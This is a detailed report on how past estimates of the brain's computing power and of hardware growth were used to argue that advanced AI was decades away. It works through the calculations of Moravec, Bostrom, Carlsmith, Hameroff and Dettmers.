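# The track record of arguments that AI was too limited by computing power to worry about

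## What the argument says and how computing power is measured

Forecasters have often estimated when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human beings by comparing the computing power of the human brain with that of computers and working out when computers will catch up. From the 1990s to the 2010s, people drew opposite conclusions from this comparison. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. Other scientists and writers thought the gap was so wide, or chips were improving so slowly, that advanced AI was many decades away, and some added that nobody needed to worry about it yet. They were making the compute-ceiling argument, that AI will stay below some level because the computing it needs will not be available.

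Written out in full, it has four steps.

1. Advanced AI needs computing power of some amount, R.
2. The computing power available, C, is far below R and grows at a known rate.
3. No method will do the job with much less than R.
4. So advanced AI is far off, and it need not worry us now.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) gave one of the clearest versions of the argument. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 10²¹ operations per second, which he called a lower bound. He also expressed doubts about the growth of computing power, and concluded that runaway machine intelligence was unlikely this century.

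The argument fails without the claim that no other method needs less computing power than the brain's. A brain is only one device that does the work, and another might need less. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, while a computer does it in a single operation. He adds that recognising predators or food is a fairer test, because evolution did not shape brains for long multiplication.

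### Late, impossible, or not worth preparing for

People who accept the argument tend to conflate three conclusions that each need different support: that advanced AI will come late, that it will never come, and that it is not worth preparing for.

If the numbers are right, the arithmetic shows that AI will arrive late, but not that it is impossible. For it to be impossible, either growth in computing must stop for good somewhere below R, or the task must be beyond computers of any size. Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, hinted at the second possibility in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern. He said that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, and that intelligence is a collection of tasks of widely differing complexity. But if a problem's mathematical structure puts it beyond every computer, it should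 be beyond brains too, unless brains can do something that computers cannot. A few thinkers, including Roger Penrose, have held that they can. On that view, more hardware would not help, so it is hardly a claim about computing power.

A forecaster can be right that AI is decades away but wrong that nobody should start preparing, because when to start also depends on how long preparation takes. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, observed that people might act differently if they knew of a heightened chance of human-level AI within ten years than if they knew the hardware would be inadequate for forty. That seems right, but waiting makes sense in the second case only if preparation takes much less than forty years and the forty-year estimate is reliable.

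### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computing, and FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Writers have used "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for both, which is why one online post is titled *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*. Multiplying speed by time gives an amount, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Earlier authors, including Moravec, measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, but Grace used an empirical formula that turns 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. She judged the match close enough for forecasts in which a tenfold difference in computing power corresponds to about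 four years.

Modern AI systems use computing twice over. Developers first train a model, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) over a large body of examples. Then people run it. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, one pass through a standard model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on an example costs three times as much, because the adjustments flow back through the model. For a language model this gives

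training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

where an example is a token, a word or piece of a word. A model with 10¹¹ parameters that trains once on 10¹³ tokens therefore needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while each token it later reads or writes costs about 2 × 10¹¹. Where the design of a model is secret, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' top speed by the time they ran and by the share of that speed they achieved, which in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent.

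Training a model can take far more computing than running it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. The totals are closer when a model is run many times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculated from this that a year of running the models took roughly as much computing as a year of training them.

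Estimates of the brain's computing power are speeds, measured in FLOP/s, while training compute is a total amount, measured in FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. A single machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 3,200 years to perform that much computation. Someone who argues that AI lacks the computing power to match a brain may mean that no machine is fast enough to run the finished system, or that nobody can afford to train it. Hardware that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

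### From a requirement to a date

If available computing doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at C × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the arrival formula:

year of arrival = starting year + doubling time × log₂(R/C)

R and C can both be speeds or both be amounts, provided they are the same kind of thing.

If AI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as exists, closing the gap takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 18 months each, that is 15 years. If the requirement R turns out to be a thousand times higher, the gap becomes a million, which takes about twenty doublings, or 30 years. Another factor of 1,000 raises the wait to 45 years. Each thousandfold increase in R adds 15 years, however large R already was.

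The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He started from the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and used two estimates of the brain's computing power that differed by a factor of 1,000.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling time | Date from the formula | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|---|---|
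| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 2004 | 2004 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 2007 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 2014 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 2022 | 2024 |

Bostrom's dates run up to two years later than the formula's, which hardly matters at this level of precision. He also remarked that raising the upper brain estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. In another paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019.

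Grace's figures show how the formula turns very large disagreements about the brain's computing requirements into much smaller disagreements about dates. She assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold every four years and asked when the hardware to run a brain would compete on price with a person who costs $100 an hour. On Moravec's brain estimate, it already did by 2015. An estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s put the date about four years away, and estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ put it 12, 28 and 40 years away. The highest and lowest requirements differ by a factor of more than 10¹¹, while the dates differ by roughly half a century.

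The doubling time affects the answer more, because it multiplies the whole wait. A millionfold gap takes 30 years to close at 18 months per doubling and 60 at three years. If growth stops while C is still below R, the gap never closes. A sceptic who wants to argue for a long delay therefore gains more by arguing that chip progress will slow than by adding one more complication to the neuron. Extrapolations were usually based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom conceded that it had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so.

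C also depends on whose computing power is counted. Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. Grace thought someone would build the machine once it cost $1 million, and that difference alone makes the date a bit over a decade earlier. Bostrom used the world's best supercomputer, then allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to a similar one.

### How people estimate the brain

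The classic values of R are based on the brain, and Carlsmith's report is the fullest review of the methods for estimating them. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He calls his own figures back-of-the-envelope. The report covers four methods.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computing power it would take to model the brain's working parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. His shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts with a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons, joined at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to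 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A separate allowance for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire comes to much the same range. He thinks learning plausibly fits within it too, though he is less sure of that.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith tried it with an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match the human recognition speed of ten pictures a second. For his middle case, he supposed that a truly human-level version would need 100 times more and that the task occupies one per cent of the visual cortex. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes the inputs as "very made-up". Neural networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina give higher estimates, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but he gives them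 little weight because they may use far more computing power than the retina's job requires.

The limit method starts from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Landauer's principle in physics sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. The true requirement could be higher, because the brain's own operations need not resemble FLOP, but several of the experts were confident that it is far lower. The communication method estimates how fast the brain computes by comparing how fast brains and computers move information. One such comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less and another suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith had not vetted either.

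He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. An appendix gives probabilities for the narrower question of how much computing power is needed to run a model with a part for every neuron and synapse: about 15 per cent for less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30 per cent for 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, 30 per cent for 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, 20 per cent for 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, and 5 per cent for more than 10²¹.

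Neuroscience does not settle the question, and experts disagree in large part because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start from simple models of the neuron that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the cell's full biochemical complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. There is so little data that neither side can usually produce the evidence the other asks for.

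Another problem is that the compute-ceiling argument needs a lower bound on the computing required for human-level AI, while these methods use the brain to estimate an amount that would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge by studying the one bridge in town. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not how few would do. The essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accordingly treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI requires. Anyone who uses a brain estimate for R therefore has to add a reason why engineers will not find a way that takes less computing.

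Having enough hardware does not mean that AI will arrive soon. In 2020, a V100 graphics chip, which cost about $10,000, reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷. According to Epoch AI, the later H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a single chip almost exactly matches Carlsmith's central estimate. But Carlsmith warned that memory might still fall short and that creating the software could be extremely difficult.

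### Which claims count

To keep general pessimism about AI out of the record, this report counts a claim only if its author names a computing requirement or a limit on the growth of computing, and draws a date or a reassurance from it. Dettmers meets both conditions. Bostrom and Moravec do too, and their early dates make them the natural comparison. Myhrvold's remark does not qualify because it gives neither a requirement nor a limit on growth.

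Few published claims meet the rule cleanly. Many also rest on ignorance of the brain or of software, which are separate obstacles from computing power. Bostrom himself allowed that human-level AI might be unexpectedly hard to build if the brain depended on a vast amount of inborn wiring, because researchers would have to work out that wiring piece by piece and faster chips would not supply it. Machine learning makes the obstacles harder to separate. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. A lack of software can therefore be a lack of the computing power needed to train it. It is fair to score only the part of a mixed claim that concerns computing power. If AI had stayed weak for lack of ideas while chips improved rapidly, a sceptic who blamed the chips would still have been wrong about them.

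## The view that neurons compute far more than standard estimates allow

Estimates of the brain's computing power that count signals across synapses treat a neuron as little more than a switch, which adds up its inputs and then fires or stays silent. Some scientists think this leaves out most of what the cell does, and that matching the brain would take millions or billions of times more computing power than these estimates suggest.

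Their case starts from the ordinary biology of neurons, which receive inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, where signals combine locally before reaching the cell body. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, collected evidence that chemistry not shown in a wiring diagram matters too. One kind of receptor opens only if a transmitter has bound to it and earlier signals have altered the voltage across the membrane, so a single molecule can detect a coincidence. Some chemical signals act within milliseconds and others last for days. Hormones reach neurons from distant organs, and nitric oxide spreads between neighbouring cells without passing through a synapse.

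The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, adds the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism with no synapses. It swims, finds food and mates, avoids predators and, he says, learns. If one cell can do all this with its internal machinery, it seems odd to suppose that a neuron's machinery does no more than a switch. It is still unclear how much of this activity a machine would have to reproduce, and how many operations that would take.

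### Vinge's caveat

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), took this view seriously but expected it to be wrong. He predicted machines of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He called their arrival the Singularity, because such machines would design still better ones and progress would escape human control. He based the forecast on the steady improvement of hardware, and thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as brains. He expected it to require hardware substantially more powerful than brains, because developing the software would involve many false starts.

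Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how close computers were to matching the brain's power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000. Most agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. Another minority conjectured that single neurons might be far more capable than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could fall short by a factor of 10¹⁰.

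Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, "we might never see a Singularity". The gap alone would only delay it, since a factor of 10¹⁰ is about 33 doublings, which at 18 months each take 50 years and give a date around 2042. To reach "never", Vinge also supposed that hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work that further progress required. Hardware did not level off then, and the Fugaku supercomputer of 2020 was more than 250,000 times as fast as the fastest machine of 1997.

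Vinge did not believe the premise about neurons, so none of this counts as a failed forecast of his.

### Counting proteins instead of neurons

Hameroff had by then been arguing for some years that the relevant computing goes on inside the neuron, in microtubules. These are hollow tubes built from a protein called tubulin. In the conventional view, which the Brain Preservation Foundation summarises in an interview about his work, they help cells to divide, organise the cell's interior and carry material around it. Hameroff and his colleagues modelled each tubulin as a unit with two states, which switches according to the states of its neighbours, and found that patterns in the model could perform computations. He then multiplied:

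10⁹ tubulins per neuron × 10⁷ switches per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second per neuron

10¹⁶ per neuron × 10¹¹ neurons = 10²⁷ operations per second per brain

Hameroff and Penrose (2014) estimate that a single neuron performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. They compare this with the conventional estimate for the whole brain, which reaches the same figure by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ synapses per neuron and 10² transmissions per synapse per second.

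The total varies between accounts. In the Skeptiko interview *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, Hameroff used 10⁸ tubulins per neuron and arrived at 10²⁶. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), covering his talk live at that year's Singularity Summit, heard 10²⁵. Another estimate in circulation, 10²⁸, assumes that tubulins switch in about a nanosecond. The inputs are uncertain enough to allow all of these totals. Hameroff and Penrose note that proteins change shape over anything from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ seconds. With 10²⁰ tubulins in the brain, that range alone would give totals from 10²⁶ to 10³¹.

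Hameroff recalls that his figure pushed the target for matching the brain "far into the future" and made him unpopular among AI researchers. The arrival formula partly supports his claim about the delay. Raising the requirement from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁷ adds between 36 and 37 doublings, or about 55 years at 18 months each. The delay is about 45 years with the 10²⁵ figure from the 2009 talk, and about 60 years with 10²⁸. Someone who had expected the hardware in 2020 would now expect it between 2065 and 2080.

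Thagard also counted proteins, but more roughly. He was answering Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected computers to reach that around 2020. Thagard supposed that every protein in the brain might be a small processor, and put their number at 10¹⁷. He guessed that one neuron might influence a million others through hormones, and multiplied the two numbers to get 10²³ calculations per second. But he had started from a billion proteins for each of 100 billion neurons, which makes 10²⁰ proteins, so the product should have been 10²⁶. He also left out how often proteins act, so the result is a number of calculations per second only if each protein acts once a second on each connection.

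Thagard offered all this as a supposition, and he acknowledged that his 10²³ was still less than Kurzweil expected of computers by 2060. He also allowed that engineers might use other means to build machines that were intelligent in special areas, as IBM had done with chess, but he doubted that such machines would have the full range of human mental capacities.

### Objections to the protein count

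Critics of Hameroff have mostly attacked a different part of his work, the claim he shares with Penrose that microtubules are quantum computers. On this view, tubulins can be in two states at once, and consciousness occurs when these combined states collapse. The physicist Max Tegmark is the best-known proponent of the objection that contact with the surroundings would destroy such states, a process called decoherence. The inside of a cell is warm and crowded, and Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* notes that no known mechanism would protect microtubules from decoherence. In Moravec's satirical review *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a future robot recalls that the experts had found the whole idea "over the top".

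In response, *Orch OR*, a page on Hameroff's website, cites working quantum effects in the proteins that plants use for photosynthesis, and coherent vibrations in microtubules at ordinary temperatures. Discover's *Can Quantum Physics Explain Consciousness?* judged that newer findings made some of his claims more plausible without confirming the theory, which seems fair. The photosynthesis findings suggest that warmth does not rule out every quantum effect in living things, but they do not show that neurons use any of these effects to compute.

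The quantum dispute matters less for forecasting hardware, however. Hameroff's calculation treats tubulins as ordinary two-state switches, and he told Skeptiko that he had reached his total "without even bringing in the quantum business". Decoherence could therefore disprove the theory of consciousness without changing the total.

Energy is a more serious problem for this estimate. If each of the 10²⁷ switches per second erased one bit, Landauer's principle implies that the brain would need nearly three million watts instead of 20. A process that discards no information is not subject to this limit, so the estimate is not strictly impossible, but a defender would have to show that tubulins compute in this unusual way.

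The New Atlantis blogger also pointed out that the brain has no basic "operation" to count. Even among computers, one machine may need thousands of steps to do what another does in one. A tubulin flipping between two states does much less than a chip multiplying two long numbers, so comparing 10²⁷ flips with a computer's FLOP/s overstates the gap, even if every flip does useful work.

### Doubts without a number

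Other sceptics appealed to the brain's complexity without estimating how much computing power it would take to match. The science writer John Horgan wrote *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) for the June issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which was devoted to the Singularity. He reported that brain researchers found the Singularity's enthusiasts naive. One of these researchers, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, stressed that every brain is unique and changes constantly with experience. That makes a particular brain hard to copy, but it is less clear why matching the abilities of brains in general should take a lot of computing power.

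A blog post about the same issue, *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), came closer to a compute-ceiling argument, and its argument would be just as strong if neurons were simple switches. It drew on a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that evolution had compressed an enormous amount of information into genes and brains and that AI would somehow have to repeat the process. The blogger used a very crude estimate of the computing power that nature had used, and was confident that the Singularity would not happen in the blogger's lifetime. The blogger also doubted that a machine would even pass a strong version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. This argument is about the computing power needed to produce a mind, so its natural counterpart is training compute.

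The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb stated the complexity argument most directly in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). He accepted that chips would soon hold as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but said that each neuron handles information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor or logic gate. He expected the gap to persist because neuroscientists keep finding more for engineers to imitate. He compared this to space travel, where rockets improved quickly but astronomers enlarged the known universe faster, so its edge moved further out of reach.

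Loeb gave no number, and his argument works only if the number is large. If computing power doubles every 18 months, AI stays equally far away only if discoveries about the brain also double the estimated requirement every 18 months. The estimate would have to rise a millionfold over thirty years, and another millionfold over the next thirty, although the brain would be no more complicated. Loeb's real claim was that present estimates are much too low, and without a figure nobody can say how many years of delay that implies.

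He also conceded that dense networks of what he called "1950s style neurons" would be hugely disruptive and, even without further advances, would probably make whole professions obsolete. Anyone who wanted to know whether to worry about AI might have found this concession more important than his doubts about the Singularity. It implies that simple units could do much of the work people are paid for, however much a real neuron computes.

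### How the level of detail sets the date

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail inside the cell a model must include. In 2008, researchers interested in brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a software copy of it, set out eleven levels of detail. For eight of these levels, they estimated the computing speed required and the year in which $1 million would buy it. They estimated the year separately for ordinary computers, whose price for a given speed had been falling tenfold every 6.4 years, and for supercomputers, whose price had been falling tenfold every 3.7 years.

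| What the model tracks | Speed required (FLOP/s) | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons and their firing | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
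| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Hameroff's estimate of 10²⁷ falls at the level of protein complexes. Modeling the brain at that level, rather than as groups of neurons, makes the date 44 years later on the supercomputer trend and 77 years later on the other trend. The choice of price trend matters about as much, changing the date for protein complexes by 48 years. A project with $1 billion to spend could start 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on the trend.

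The forecasters asked experts at a workshop what level of detail a copy would need. Most chose something between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of small molecules. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that early emulations might have to include protein complexes or their locations. So even among people who wanted to copy a brain faithfully, few expected to need as much detail as Hameroff's calculation implies. The forecasters' own rough conclusion was that emulation would be possible before mid-century if voltages and ion channels were enough.

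Simulations of the time needed far more computing when they modeled neurons in more detail. In one, an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments. In another, a Blue Gene with 4,096 processors took about 10 seconds to simulate one second of activity in eight million much simpler neurons. The comparison is loose because the second team had also found better ways to pass messages between processors.

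### Whether a machine needs the detail

An emulator can leave out fine detail if a simpler rule can capture that detail's effects at larger scales. For example, software that emulates an old computer reproduces its logic and ignores the currents in its circuits. Nobody yet knows how much detail can be left out when emulating neurons. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into changes in behaviour. This is a reason to model individual neurons, but not necessarily their proteins.

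An AI system need not be a copy of anything, which further weakens the case for modelling neurons in detail. Moravec made this point in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) by Robin Hanson and others. Anders Sandberg, one of the commentators, objected to scaling up from the retina, because it is a thin and highly regular tissue while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He based his own estimate on the cortex, assuming 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ links that each carry 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this came to 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. By the arrival formula, the correction adds a delay of about ten years, and Sandberg drew no reassurance from it.

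Moravec replied that the volume of brain tissue is a better guide than the number of cells, since evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also thought counting switching events measured the wrong thing: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

His reply applies more strongly to more detailed models of the cell. A model of voltages and ion channels needs 10²² FLOP/s, slightly above the limit that Landauer's principle sets for the brain's power supply, and models of the chemistry need thousands of times more. Unless the brain computes without discarding information, most of that arithmetic cannot correspond to computing that the brain does. The simulation needs it to work out, step by step, chemistry that happens in a living cell without being calculated. To turn such figures into a requirement for AI, a sceptic would have to name something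 that people do and that simpler units cannot do at any affordable scale. Neither Hameroff, in his calculation, nor Loeb, in his essay, does this.

Some recent forecasters treat emulating a human brain as a separate project from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, puts the first emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest and estimates that each copy would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that is 1 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, between the second and third rows of the table. The post finds that forecasters expect AGI sooner, with almost no overlap between the two ranges of dates.

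## Tim Dettmers's 2015 calculation that brain-level computing was decades away

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, quantified the comparison that Loeb left vague. He estimated the brain's computing power from the electrical and chemical signals that pass through each neuron, then calculated when supercomputers would match it. He was answering Kurzweil's forecast that AI would at least match human intelligence by 2030, about ten years after the necessary hardware arrived.

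Dettmers thought the neuroscience behind Kurzweil's estimate, which dated from 2005, was outdated. He reckoned that knowledge of the brain doubled about every year, so people in 2005 had known less than 1 per cent of what they knew in 2015. This alone is a weak reason to raise the estimate, because new discoveries could also lower it. His stronger argument is based on a model of what a single neuron does.

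### A neuron as a small neural network

Dettmers compared each neuron to a convolutional network, the kind of AI system that dominated image recognition at the time. The network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the picture's values underneath and adds the results, so one filter can detect the same edge or curve anywhere. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Computed directly, a convolution takes about N × K multiplications, where N is the number of input values and K is the number of values in the filter.

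Dettmers matched the steps in a convolutional network to processes in a neuron. He treated the amount of transmitter reaching a synapse, multiplied by the number of receptors there, as the weight of a connection. Charge then spreads along the dendrites, which he modelled as a convolution. Dendrites also produce electrical spikes, and he said researchers were first able to show in 2013 that these mattered for processing information. A dendritic spike raises the charge in neighbouring branches, which he likened to pooling. Finally, the cell fires or fails to fire, partly by chance. He concluded that one neuron was about as complex as a network with two convolutional layers.

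To count the operations, he needed the sizes of the input and the filter in space and time. He based the spatial sizes on the numbers of synapses, dendrites and branches. People take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames a second, so he chose five time steps.

### The multiplication

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, went through the resulting formula term by term:

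8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

The arithmetic is correct. The first bracket is the input to the convolution and the second is the filter. Each neuron therefore needs 62.5 million operations per update, or 12.5 billion per second. The 200 is an average firing rate that Dettmers took from the simpler kind of estimate he was criticising.

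The other numbers are averages for the whole brain. Dettmers also gave separate dimensions for two kinds of cell in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds about three-quarters of its neurons. These are the tiny, numerous granule cells and the large, rare Purkinje cells. Applying the same formula to each kind shows which cells the operations come from.

| Cells | Number | Synapses on each | Dendrites × branches | FLOP/s from the formula |
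|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cells | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 15 | 4 × 3 | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Purkinje cells | 10⁸ | 100,000 | 1,000 × 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Whole brain, average values | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 50 × 5 | 1.075 × 10²¹ |

By these figures, Purkinje cells, roughly one neuron in 860, do about half of the brain's computing. Using averages for every neuron overestimates granule cells, which get 10,000 synapses each when Dettmers counted about 15, but it also underestimates Purkinje cells, and the two errors nearly cancel. Using separate figures for these two cell types and the average for all other neurons gives a total of 9.5 × 10²⁰.

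Dettmers's treatment of time is less consistent. He derived the five time steps from video frames lasting a thirtieth of a second, but then assumed that each neuron repeats the calculation 200 times a second. One update per step would give 30 updates a second and lower his total to 1.6 × 10²⁰.

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because he had left out so much, including learning, the shape of the dendrites, direct electrical connections between cells, gene regulation, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He thought signals travelling backwards from the cell body might almost double the total on their own. He omitted some processes because nobody had the data to model them.

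### Twenty-one doublings

Dettmers compared his estimate for the brain with the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world. The official ranking of supercomputers uses a test called LINPACK, which mostly measures raw arithmetic. He preferred a newer test, HPCG, which requires more data movement and so better reflects the speed of practical programs. Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaflop/s (5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) on that test. His estimate for the brain is 1.85 million times that, a gap of 20.8 doublings, which he rounded to 21.

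Dettmers gave three dates for brain-level computing. If computing power doubles every 1.8 years, which he described as the average of the previous 60 years, the date is 2053, and if it doubles every three years, the date is 2078. Both agree with the arrival formula. The earliest date, 2037, does not follow from Moore's law, the growth rate he gave for it, because 21 doublings in 22 years means one every 12.6 months. Doubling every two years would give 2057, and doubling every 18 months about 2047, so 2037 is more optimistic than his premises allowed. He may have had supercomputers in mind, since the fastest ones doubled in speed about every 15 months between 1997 and 2020.

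Dettmers considered dates after 2080 the most realistic, and thought that even a date beyond 2100 might be close to correct. If computing power doubles every three years, moving the date from 2078 to 2100 would require him to have underestimated the computing needed, or overestimated the computing available, by a factor of about 160. He had omitted so many processes that he could reasonably think his error was that large.

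His preference for the slow rate came from several limits on hardware:

- **Electricity.** Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, at a cost of about $23 million a year. At the same efficiency, a machine 1.85 million times as fast would draw about 44 terawatts, more than twice what humanity uses for all purposes.
- **Memory.** Processors kept getting faster, but the rate at which they could fetch data from memory had barely changed. Moving a number already took longer than calculating with it. Dettmers expected stacked memory chips to help for a while and saw nothing to follow them.
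- **Networks.** To train one network on many machines, engineers must keep its parameters synchronised, which takes a lot of communication. Network speeds doubled only about every three years. He wrote that on some of the world's top supercomputers, deep learning would run slower than on a desktop.
- **Factories.** A chip plant cost about $9 billion, and the price had been rising by 7 to 10 per cent a year.
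- **Transistor size.** He expected electrons to start leaking between circuits in 2016 or 2017, through an effect called quantum tunnelling. By about 2025 a transistor would be little more than a handful of atoms across.

These were real engineering problems, and Dettmers knew the network problem from building systems that trained neural networks across many graphics chips. But he extrapolated from general-purpose supercomputers, and companies could instead design hardware for neural networks. In 2015 he described network equipment at 100 gigabits per second as a milestone that nobody would surpass for quite a while. In August 2016 a reader who posted as J R linked to news of a planned deep-learning chip with 2.4 terabits per second of communication capacity, and Dettmers replied that such chips might be the future. The two speeds are only loosely comparable, because the first is for cables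 between machines and the second is for links between chips.

His choice of benchmark also proved too pessimistic. Supercomputers typically reach a few per cent of their top speed on HPCG, and Dettmers expected deep learning to do worse. Developers of large models later got 30 to 50 per cent of theirs.

### Why he expected no shortcut

The forecast also depends on the claim, which Dettmers defended, that no method that needs less computing will work. Programs in 2015 beat people at some image-recognition tests with far less computing than he attributed to the brain. He replied that the programs were only good at naming things in pictures taken out of context. Someone looking at an unfamiliar plant may not know its name but can tell roughly how much water it needs, whether it is young or old and how it would feel to touch. A person can also recognise an old classmate without remembering her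 name. An example of failed recognition is being unable to tell whether a distant figure waving at a station is a friend. He thought human-level vision in this fuller sense was far away.

Dettmers called it "rather arrogant" for people who did not know how the brain learns to expect better algorithms than the brain's. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and he cited evidence that animals have about as many neurons as their diet can support, so evolution should have strongly favoured brains that do the most with each calorie. This is a good reason to think brains use energy efficiently, but engineers do not face the same constraints. A brain must run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and evolution had to build it out of cells. One programmer replied in 2015 that someone can write a program in a slow language and run it on the smallest computer that can handle it. The program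 would use nearly all of that computer's capacity, but a rewritten version might need far less.

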